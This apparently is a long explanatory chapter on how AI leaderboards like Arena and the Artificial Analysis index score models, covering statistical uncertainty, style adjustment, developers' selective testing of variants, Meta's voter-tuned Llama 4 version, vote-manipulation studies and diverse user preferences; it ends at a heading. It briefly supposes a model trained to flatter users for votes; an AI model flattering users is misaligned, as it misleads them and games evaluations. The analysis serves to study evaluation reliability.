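P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(a − b)))

This is the simple formula from item response theory, with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty. Using powers of 10 instead of e changes only the size of the unit. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, multiplies them by 400 and adds a constant to get Arena points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the constant is set so that Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model,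 scores exactly 1,114 points. The constant is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

The formula can also rank two models that users have never compared directly. If A gets 64% of the votes against C, and B gets 55% against C, then A is 100 points above C and B is 35 points above it. A is therefore 65 points ahead of B and should get about 59% of the votes if users compared the two directly. The prediction can fail if A's strengths match C's weaknesses.

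A tie counts as half a win for each model. If 450 of 1,000 users prefer model A, 350 prefer model B and 200 declare a tie, A has 55% of the votes and a lead of 35 points. If Arena dropped the ties instead, A would have 56% and a lead of 44 points.

### The gaps at the top

A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51.4% of its direct contests with the model below it. With n votes, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × 0.5/√n on either side of the observed share. An interval around 51.4% therefore needs about 4,600 direct votes to exclude an even split. A tester would need about twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

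Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026. The table shows the same calculation for the leader and some lower-ranked models.

| Rank | Model | Points | Leader's expected share of direct votes | Direct votes needed to exclude an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 52.2% | 2,100 |
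| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,512 | 52.2% | 2,100 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 1,493 | 54.9% | 400 |

Voters would prefer the top-ranked model to the fifteenth only about 55 times in 100. For many users, price will matter more than a difference of that size. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eleventh place, costs about a fifth as much per task as Gemini 4 Carbon and should still win about 46% of votes between the two. Arena reports that the top two models on software questions are even closer, at 1,549 and 1,548 points. Confirming a one-point lead would take about 460,000 direct votes.

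No OpenAI model is in Arena's top 15, although GPT-6 Astra joined the leaderboard in September and had the highest scores in OpenAI's tables for GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath Tier 4. Voters evidently reward something other than the ability to solve very hard problems.

### When two models count as tied

When two models are compared, most of the votes on each come from contests with other opponents, so the uncertainty in a model's score depends on all its votes. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which copies Arena's published data, gives late-October 95% intervals of 1,518 to 1,537 for Gemini 4 Carbon, based on 4,403 votes, and 1,511 to 1,524 for Gemini 4 Argon, based on 10,083. With errors of that size, a 7-point lead is only about 1.2 standard errors. Models with about 30,000 votes have margins of error of just under 5 points, so a gap between two of them must be about 7 points to pass the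 usual test for significance.

Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the range of places a model could hold given every model's interval. Arena calculates a model's best rank by counting the models whose whole interval lies above its own and adding one. For the worst rank, it counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval and adds one. The table applies this method to three models from the leaderboard of 22 October, as if they were the only models on it.

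| Model | 95% interval | Rank spread among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,511 to 1,524 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,502 to 1,516 | 1 to 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,491 to 1,500 | 3 |

Arena treats models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is stricter than the usual test of the gap between two scores. If two models each have a margin of error of 7 points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 14 points, but a gap of 10 is already about 1.96 standard errors if the errors are independent. A reader comparing only two models can instead divide the gap by its standard error.

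Newer and older models also differ greatly in their number of votes. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to contests between models that meet often, so that these don't dominate the calculation. This makes the ranking fairer but widens the intervals.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, whether or not the content is better. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, three of Arena's researchers describe how they adjust for this. They add the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of winning depends on

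(a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold passages. Each g is the effect of that feature, which the program estimates together with the models' strengths. It can do this because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent in some contests and shorter ones in others.

The length difference is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. A gap of 20 tokens is a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Suppose model A usually writes 600 tokens where B writes 400, a difference of 0.2. If a difference of 1 were worth 100 points, length would account for 20 points of A's lead, and adjusting for it would shrink a 30-point lead to 10.

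Length mattered far more than the other features. When Li and colleagues made the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the frontier models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The adjusted ranking is now Arena's default view for text. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone.

The adjustment can remove too much or too little. Some long answers are better because they explain more, and the formula may count part of that quality as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to measure the effects of length and formatting in randomised trials. The formula also can't adjust for features nobody has measured, so a developer could still gain votes by training a model to flatter users.

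### The case against Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025, and concluded that Arena's rules gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Arena disputed most of the findings in a published reply. It also has a stake in the dispute, because it relies on the large developers for models to test.

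The central complaint is that developers can privately test unreleased models on Arena under code names, see the scores and release only the variant they like best. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants on the main site from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private variants from academic groups.

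Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also counted nine pre-release tests by Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs such as OpenAI or xAI ran. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only in conversations with Arena in late 2024, and that Cohere then submitted variants as part of their study. Both accounts could be true. If the rules allowed everyone to test many variants but few developers realised it, the large companies would have had an advantage without deliberate favouritism.

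### How much a developer gains by choosing the best variant

As with repeated submissions to a private test set, the best of several equal variants scores too high by luck. The best of 10 is expected to be about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best of 27 about 2. When a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, the standard error is roughly 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives these expected gains:

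| Equal variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported much larger gains, though their paper gives two different figures: about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 for 20. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation mixes lucky votes with real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues drew the scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, and that width determines the result. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the figures in the table.

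Arena is right about how much of a score comes from luck, and that this part shrinks as new votes arrive. If a variant starts with 3,000 lucky votes and then collects 27,000 ordinary ones, a 13-point error falls to about 1 point. But until the error shrinks, 11 extra points can raise a model several places. A model with a true score of 1,502 would move from about eighth to third on the November leaderboard.

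Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the intervals overlap, so the scores aren't evidence that the site treated the copies differently. The gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from such chance differences.

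Two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059. The gap was about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably real. Arena considers it a benefit when voters help a developer find its best version, which is reasonable as long as the developer releases that version. Such testing still favours developers who can afford many variants, and the version that Arena's voters like best may not be best for other users.

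### Who receives the data

Developers see the prompts that Arena sends to their models and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. A single model from one of these companies took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests. For Reka, a small developer, the highest figure was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Its weighting of votes can correct the scores for the uneven sampling, but some developers still collect more data than others.

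The two sides also published very different figures for open models, mainly because they counted different things:

| Kind of model | Share of data, by Singh and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|
| Closed | 61.4% |
| Open-weight: anyone can download the model | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source | 8.9% |

LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, while LMArena's also includes open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, so there is little disagreement. LMArena has also said that over 40% of contests include an open model, which is a different measure. Each contest has two places, so if exactly 40% of contests included an open model, open models would fill between 20% and 40% of the places.

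To test the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on three mixtures with different shares of it, keeping the total amount of training the same. On ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from Arena, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The data helped little on other tasks. This is a clear case of training on the test task, and it suggests that the models learned what Arena's users ask and like more than they gained in general ability.

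Arena replied that ArenaHard is a different test. It has 500 fixed prompts, and a language model judges the answers, whereas people judge them on Arena. The objection is fair, and the experiment doesn't show how many Arena points the training would have added. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overstate the progress of a model trained to do well on it.

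Finally, the researchers complained that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, while its official list of retired models included only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts and old opponents. If users now ask harder questions, that score may no longer be comparable with those of newer models.

### What Arena has changed

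Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Only the developer gets the score of an unreleased variant |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated maximum |
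| Retire closed, open-weight and open-source models in equal proportions | No such rule |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty quickly | Public models usually have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena has made other changes that address lucky votes. In a May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a new model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. The current policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

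To get a score before a model's release, a developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. As recently as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can change a model's style. The current version no longer mentions this option.

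The policy has become less open in one respect. In the May 2025 version, Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but in the current one it promises only "portions" of its data. The ranking code is public, so outsiders can check the calculation, but only on the votes Arena releases.

Readers still can't find out how many variants a developer tested, so they can treat a preliminary lead of less than about 20 points as unproven. The best of 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each would gain about that much by luck, on average.

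### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and it ranked second on Arena. Users who downloaded the model found it worse than models ranked below it. The version on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one Meta had released.

Arena said on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

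The public version is now 260th of 427 models, behind many newer models but also behind Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, which is 252nd. The experimental version did far better. In a sample ranking published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, it is only 4 points behind a version of Grok 3 that is now 158th on the leaderboard. Unlike the current leaderboard, the sample doesn't adjust for length and formatting, so some of the difference between the public and experimental versions may be due to style.

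Lucky votes are unlikely to explain this difference. Choosing the best of 27 equal variants would have added roughly 13 to 22 points, too little to lift an average model to second place. More likely, Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters. Arena now requires the tested and released models to be identical, which would prevent a repeat of the switch. A developer could still release a model tuned to Arena's voters and earn a high rank within the rules.

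### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In an early set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets count heavily in the Bradley–Terry model, where a loss that had a 10% chance lowers a model's score almost twice as much as a loss in an even contest.

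| Ranking | Votes | Removals needed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench's result may be more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, so its top two may be further apart.

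The removals in the table are a worst case, because Huang and colleagues' program searched for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 models were practically tied. However, Huang and colleagues also found cases where removing a small share of the votes created a tie, even though the published intervals had shown one clear leader.

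A close ranking is also easier to manipulate. Huang and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a few hundred dishonest votes, out of about 1.7 million, were enough to change the top places. In other work, a team that included researchers from Arena found that attackers could often tell which model had written an anonymous answer and vote accordingly. Careless voting can also change the ranking. When researchers replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two models moved by up to five places.

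These studies show what an attacker could do, but not that anyone has changed the real leaderboard this way. Arena makes attacks harder by detecting bots, limiting the number of votes from one internet address, and checking for unusual voting patterns. Ignoring small leads is a reader's most reliable protection, since an attacker needs far more votes to create a large one.

### What voters can judge

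Users can tell which of two birthday poems is better, but when they ask about the side effects of a drug, they often can't tell which answer is correct and may choose the one that sounds more confident. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B answers 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Voters who check the answers choose the correct one if only one is correct. When both answers are correct or both are wrong, or when voters don't check, 55% prefer B for its style.

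| Share of voters who check | A's share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.3% | A leads by 9 points |
| 30% | 46.9% | B leads by 22 points |
| None | 45.0% | B leads by 35 points |

A makes half as many errors as B, but its lead is small even if every voter checks the answers, because the models are both right or both wrong on 74% of questions, and voters then choose only on style. If few voters check, B wins, and collecting more votes would only make its lead look more certain. The adjustment for length and formatting would help if B's advantage came from long answers, but not if it came from a confident tone.

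Surge AI, which sells data from paid human evaluators and so has an interest in the argument, argues that Arena's users don't check facts and that the site has no quality control. The second claim is wrong, because Arena has filters that detect bots and arbitrary voting. But the filters can't detect a sincere voter who believes a wrong answer.

Arena has tried to make the votes more informative by ranking models separately on difficult prompts. Its Expert leaderboard uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning. People who can write such a question are probably better at judging the responses, though someone may ask an expert question because they don't know the answer.

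Votes are most useful for qualities that users can judge immediately, such as whether an explanation is clear or an email has the right tone. They are more informative when the voter can test the answer, as programmers can when they vote inside a code editor. A short exchange gives little information about whether a model will stay accurate over a week of work. Users want different things from a model, so even a well-measured Arena score may not reflect a particular user's preferences.

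## Combining the preferences of users who want different things

Users have heterogeneous preferences when they differ in which model they prefer by more than chance would explain. Arena's formula gives each model a single strength, as if all the votes came from one typical user. When users disagree strongly, the ranking can serve many of them badly, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't help.

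A single ranking can place a model first even though few users like it best. Suppose 45% of users want short answers, 45% want long ones and 10% want something in between. A model that writes medium-length answers beats the short-answer model by 55% to 45%, because users who like long answers prefer medium to short. It beats the long-answer model by the same margin, so it ranks first, although 90% of users prefer one of the other two.

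### Two groups with opposite preferences

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, in which 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order.

In every pair, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet gets 60% of the votes. If users compare all the pairs equally often, model a wins 60% of its comparisons, b 56%, c 52%, d 48%, e 44% and f 40%. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore ranks the models in alphabetical order, with a first and f last.

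Suppose each user tries only the top three models. The majority finds its favourite, a, immediately. The minority tries a, b and c, the three models it likes least, and never reaches its favourite, f.

A different population can produce the same votes. Haghtalab and colleagues' second population has ten groups of equal size, each with its own ranking. Voters again split 60 to 40 on every pair in favour of the model with the earlier letter, so the formula again ranks the models from a to f.

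| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the earlier letter in each pair | 60% | 60% |
| Users' favourite models | a for 60%, f for 40% | a for 50%, b for 30%, c for 20% |
| Position of f in users' own rankings | Last for 60%, first for 40% | Fourth for everyone |
| Users who prefer f to all of a, b and c | 40% | None |

In the second population, the top three include everyone's favourite. Nobody can tell from the pairwise totals which population cast the votes. Checking how well the formula fits doesn't help, because it makes the same errors in both populations. It predicts that a will get about 53% of the votes against b and 66% against f, when the true figure is 60% against each.

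Two votes from the same person would reveal the difference. In both populations, 40% of users prefer f to a. In the first, all of those users also prefer f to b, and in the second, none do. A site therefore needs to record which votes came from the same user and collect several from each user.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a fairness test from research on electing committees. The top k models are locally stable if, for every excluded model, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. The idea is that if k places serve all users, a group of more than 1/k of them that agrees on a model can reasonably expect that model to get a place.

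For the first population, the strongest objection to each list comes from the 40% who prefer f:

| Models on the list | Most users who may prefer an excluded model | Users who prefer f to the whole list | Locally stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 40% | Yes |
| a, b | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| a, b, c | 33% | 40% | No |
| a, b, c, d | 25% | 40% | No |
| a, b, c, d, e | 20% | 40% | No |

In the second population, the same ranking passes at every length. In the first, moving f, the minority's favourite, up to second place is enough to make every list stable. The majority's favourite stays at the top.

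Local stability is a weak requirement for short lists. A list of one model always passes, because it would fail only if more than 100% of users preferred another model. The order f, a, b, c, d, e would therefore also pass at every length, although 60% of users prefer a to f. Local stability helps to decide which models belong on a shortlist, but not which should come first.

### How the proposed method works

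Haghtalab and colleagues' method builds the list in rounds:

1. Ask a sample of users to compare several pairs each, and choose one or more models that suit many of these users.
2. Set aside the users whom the chosen models serve well.
3. Repeat with the remaining users, adding models until the list is full.

In a simplified version of the six-model example, the first round selects model a and sets aside the 60% of users who like it best. The second round counts only the preferences of the other 40% and selects model f.

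Haghtalab and colleagues prove a limit on how unfair the resulting list can be, but it is too loose to matter for most leaderboards. For a list of fixed length, the limit is about 16 times the share of users that local stability permits. With ten models, that is 160% of users, so any list would meet it. For a full ranking the factor is about 64, so the limit doesn't constrain the top 20 either.

The evidence for shorter lists comes from simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from a public set of Arena votes and created a group of simulated users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each group's rankings varied around Arena's ranking for its category, and categories with more votes had more users.

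When users within a group were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for its top four and top five models. Failing for the top five means that more than 20% of users preferred one excluded model to all five. With more variation within groups, the ranking failed only for the top five. With the most variation, it didn't fail at all, because no large group agreed on an excluded model. Both versions of the new method passed at every list length.

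The simulated groups differ only in the kind of prompt they represent, so the experiment doesn't test disagreement between people who ask the same questions. It also assumes each user has a fixed ranking and always votes according to it. Real users may prefer different models for different prompts, and a model's answers vary from run to run.

The method also can't use Arena's existing votes, because it has to choose which pairs to show each user based on earlier votes. It needs more comparisons from each user as the list grows, but in an early set of Arena data, only 115 of 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times.

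### How much individual users differ

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of those 115 users and compared the results with the overall ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.04, which is almost no relationship, when they used the Bradley–Terry formula. It was 0.43 when they used Elo, a chess rating that moves up or down a little after each contest. They conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

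Much of this disagreement is probably due to chance. The users asked an average of 59 questions each, so a typical user saw each model about six times. By the rough formula for Arena scores, six votes give a standard error of about 140 points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, even the rankings of users with identical tastes would have an average correlation of about 0.57 with the overall ranking.

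The correlation of 0.04 is especially doubtful. Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 can't come from users' tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that Bradley–Terry gives extreme scores when there are few votes, since its estimate of a model's strength has no upper limit if the model wins every contest. To separate taste from chance, one could rank the models from half of a user's votes and check whether that ranking predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

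In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used a far larger dataset of 128,317 English-language contests between 105 models, from 2024 and 2025. They estimated how votes depend on the prompt, the model, 13 features of the answer such as length and tables, and the answer's accuracy, which another language model judged. They also estimated how much users' tastes vary.

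They then collected ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts and predicted how often users would prefer an answer chosen to suit them over one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user.

| What the system knows | What it chooses | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | One of ten finished answers | 54% |
| The user's tastes | One model for all of that user's prompts | 55% |
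| The prompt and the user's tastes | One of ten finished answers | 65% |
| The prompt | A model, before seeing any answers | 50% |
| 40 of the user's past votes | A model, before seeing any answers | 53% |

The 65% figure overstates how much users differ in which model they prefer. The system chooses among ten finished answers, so it also benefits when a model happens to write an unusually good one. Fradkin and colleagues found that the appeal of one model's answers to the same prompt varied by as much as the advantage the system was meant to exploit.

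For someone who has to choose a model in advance, differences in taste matter about as much as the differences in strength among Arena's leading models. Arena's November leader should win roughly 55% of the time against the model in fifteenth place, and Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 53% of users would do better with a different model from the one that is best on average.

These win rates are predicted from estimated preferences, not measured with new votes, and the ten models are now old. Users may also have less reason to switch models than the figures suggest, because they can ask for the style they want. Adding a description of each user's tastes to Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions gave it a predicted win rate of 68% against its ordinary answers on a sample of 100 prompts. Choosing among all ten models' ordinary answers gave 65% on the same prompts. Much of the gain from the instructions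 came from adding links, so it depends on how much users really value them.

### Rankings by task, prompt, user group or person

The obvious remedy is to publish more than one ranking, but each would then be based on fewer votes. The table uses the rough formula for Arena scores and a total of 10,000 votes per model. Its last two columns show the smallest lead that passes the usual significance test, in points and as a share of direct votes.

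| Ranking | Votes per model | Smallest significant lead | Share of direct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 10,000 | 10 points | 51% |
| Each of 10 equal user groups | 1,000 | 31 points | 54% |
| Each of 20 equal task categories | 500 | 43 points | 56% |
| One person with 59 votes on 20 models | about 6 | about 400 points | 91% |

**Rankings by task** are the easiest to produce, because the site already has the prompts. They suit users who mostly do one kind of work. But if Arena's top 15 models were as close within each category as they are overall, 500 votes per model wouldn't be enough to tell any of them apart.

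Models can also be **ranked by prompt**. Haghtalab and colleagues describe *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a 2025 method that predicts every model's strength on a particular prompt. Hardly any prompt receives enough votes for its own ranking, so the method learns from votes on other prompts. This avoids splitting the data, but the ranking's accuracy depends on how well those votes predict preferences on the prompt in question. Two people who type the same question also get the same ranking, even if they want different answers.

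**Rankings by user group** can reflect such differences if people in the same group want similar things. The testing company Artificial Analysis takes a similar approach with benchmarks instead of votes, publishing indexes for six fields of work that use largely the same tests with different weights. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks across several business programs, counts for 35% of the index for strategy and operations but only 5% of the legal one. Because the indexes share tests, each one still uses most of the data, although its knowledge questions come only from the relevant field. An index for lawyers still hides differences between those who draft contracts and those who argue cases.

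**Ranking models for each person** takes an impractical number of votes if each model's strength is estimated separately. Learning a person's taste for features such as length takes fewer votes, because one vote for a shorter answer gives information about every model that writes briefly. Fradkin and colleagues started from the tastes of users in general and updated them with 40 simulated votes. This achieved 58% of the additional benefit of knowing a user's tastes perfectly.

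A pluralistic leaderboard uses a single list, so it avoids dividing users into groups in advance. But it requires several votes from each user, and readers can't tell from the list which models suit them.

### When tests take the place of voters

Combining benchmarks raises the same problem. One model may do best on coding and another on law, just as two users may prefer different models. Zhang and Hardt (2024) treated each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Arrow* that Zhang and Hardt applied Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result on the limits of voting, and found a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking.

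Arrow proved that with three or more candidates and at least two voters, no method of combining rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent order for every possible set of rankings.
- If every test ranks A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two models.

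Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues compare three older models on formal logic questions, using accuracy, response time and answer length as the three voters. Shorter times and answers count as better.

| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

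GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to one of the others, so none can come first.

Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles among 23 models and found at least one in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles but breaks Arrow's last condition. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. In world history, adding a version of Llama 2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. The researchers were looking for these cases, and they combined accuracy with speed and length, which often conflict, so the counts show that such problems are easy to find but not that they usually affect the leader.

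These problems disappear when the models can be arranged in a line, from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure has one best point on the line and models score worse the further they are from it. Majority voting then always gives a consistent order. This held for every MMLU subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues examined.

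Averaging scores instead of ranks also prevents a third model from reversing the order of the first two, because adding it doesn't change their average scores. But the tester then has to decide how much a point on one test is worth compared with a point on another.

### How weights decide a close contest

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how much these decisions can matter. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, but six different models came first on at least one test. These are four of the tests:

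| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 64% |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | 61% | 72% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 46% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing tasks) | 15% | 59% | 63% |

Suppose a physicist moves the 10% weight on HLE-Diamond to CritPt. Opus loses 0.1 × (68 − 61) = 0.7 points and falls to 57.3. Astra gains 0.1 × (72 − 64) = 0.8 points and rises to 57.8, which puts it in the lead. Moving about 7% of the total weight would cancel Opus's original one-point lead. The calculation is approximate because the published totals are rounded, and because Astra's CritPt score is from high reasoning effort while its total is from maximum.

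The lead is also too small to trust with the original weights. The four coding and science tests have only 40 to 132 items each. They alone give each total a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead is about half the standard error of the difference, using the formula for independent samples. Repeated runs and a paired comparison would reduce the error somewhat. Giving CritPt more weight would increase the error, because CritPt has only 40 questions.

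A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how its scores are scaled, not just on its stated weight. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. At a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that without changing the stated weight. Similarly, when two tests have the same weight, the one with more widely spread scores affects the ranking more.

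A new version of the index can change the ranking even when the models don't change. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. In version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis, Astra was tied with Fable 5.1 at 53, six points ahead of Sol. The tests had changed as well as the weights, so reweighting alone doesn't explain the shift.

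Which model leads can also depend on the subjects a benchmark covers. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues built around fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). These fields include chip design and quantitative trading but not government or real estate, so GDPx is a reasonable choice for an investor but a poor one for a city council.

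Component scores are more useful than the total to a reader with a particular use in mind. Raschka (2026) lists Mistral Large 4's total as 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work but 13.0 for science. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general Epoch Capabilities Index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software one.

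If one model scores at least as well as another on every test a user cares about and costs less, the user can rule out the second model without deciding how much each test matters. The user needs weights only to compare the remaining models. If a small change in those weights changes which model leads, the user should treat the top models as tied.

### The case for a single ranking

Different rankings often agree about which models are good. When Artificial Analysis introduced its indexes for six fields, Claude Fable 5 led all of them, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports. The indexes share most of their tests, so this is weaker evidence than six independent wins, but it shows that changing the weights makes little difference when one model has a clear lead.

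*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, provides a more systematic check. It ranks 13 models by combining nine measures, then repeats the ranking with each measure dropped in turn and with several other weightings. The same three models always came top, and the lowest Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order.

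Fradkin and colleagues found that users valued accuracy most on average, although its importance varied widely from user to user. A model that makes fewer mistakes will therefore appeal to many people who disagree about length and tone.

Publishing many rankings also gives developers more chances to claim first place. If ten equally good models compete in 20 independent rankings, each has about an 88% chance of coming first in at least one by luck. A developer can then advertise that ranking and ignore the other 19. A single index with weights fixed in advance makes such selective advertising harder. Artificial Analysis argues that its index is the most useful summary available for comparing language models, but acknowledges that it may not suit every use. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but a broad average is a sensible starting point when a user's needs are unknown.

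A single ranking is most useful when everyone has to use the same model. In the six-model example, if both groups feel equally strongly, a company that can pay for only one model should choose a, because 60% of its staff prefer it. If it can pay for two, it should add f, even though f ranks last.

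## Comparing models on the work their users need done

Public rankings can narrow a long list of models to two or three candidates. A user can then give those candidates the same real tasks and compare the results, including how long it takes to correct the mistakes.

### Running a private trial

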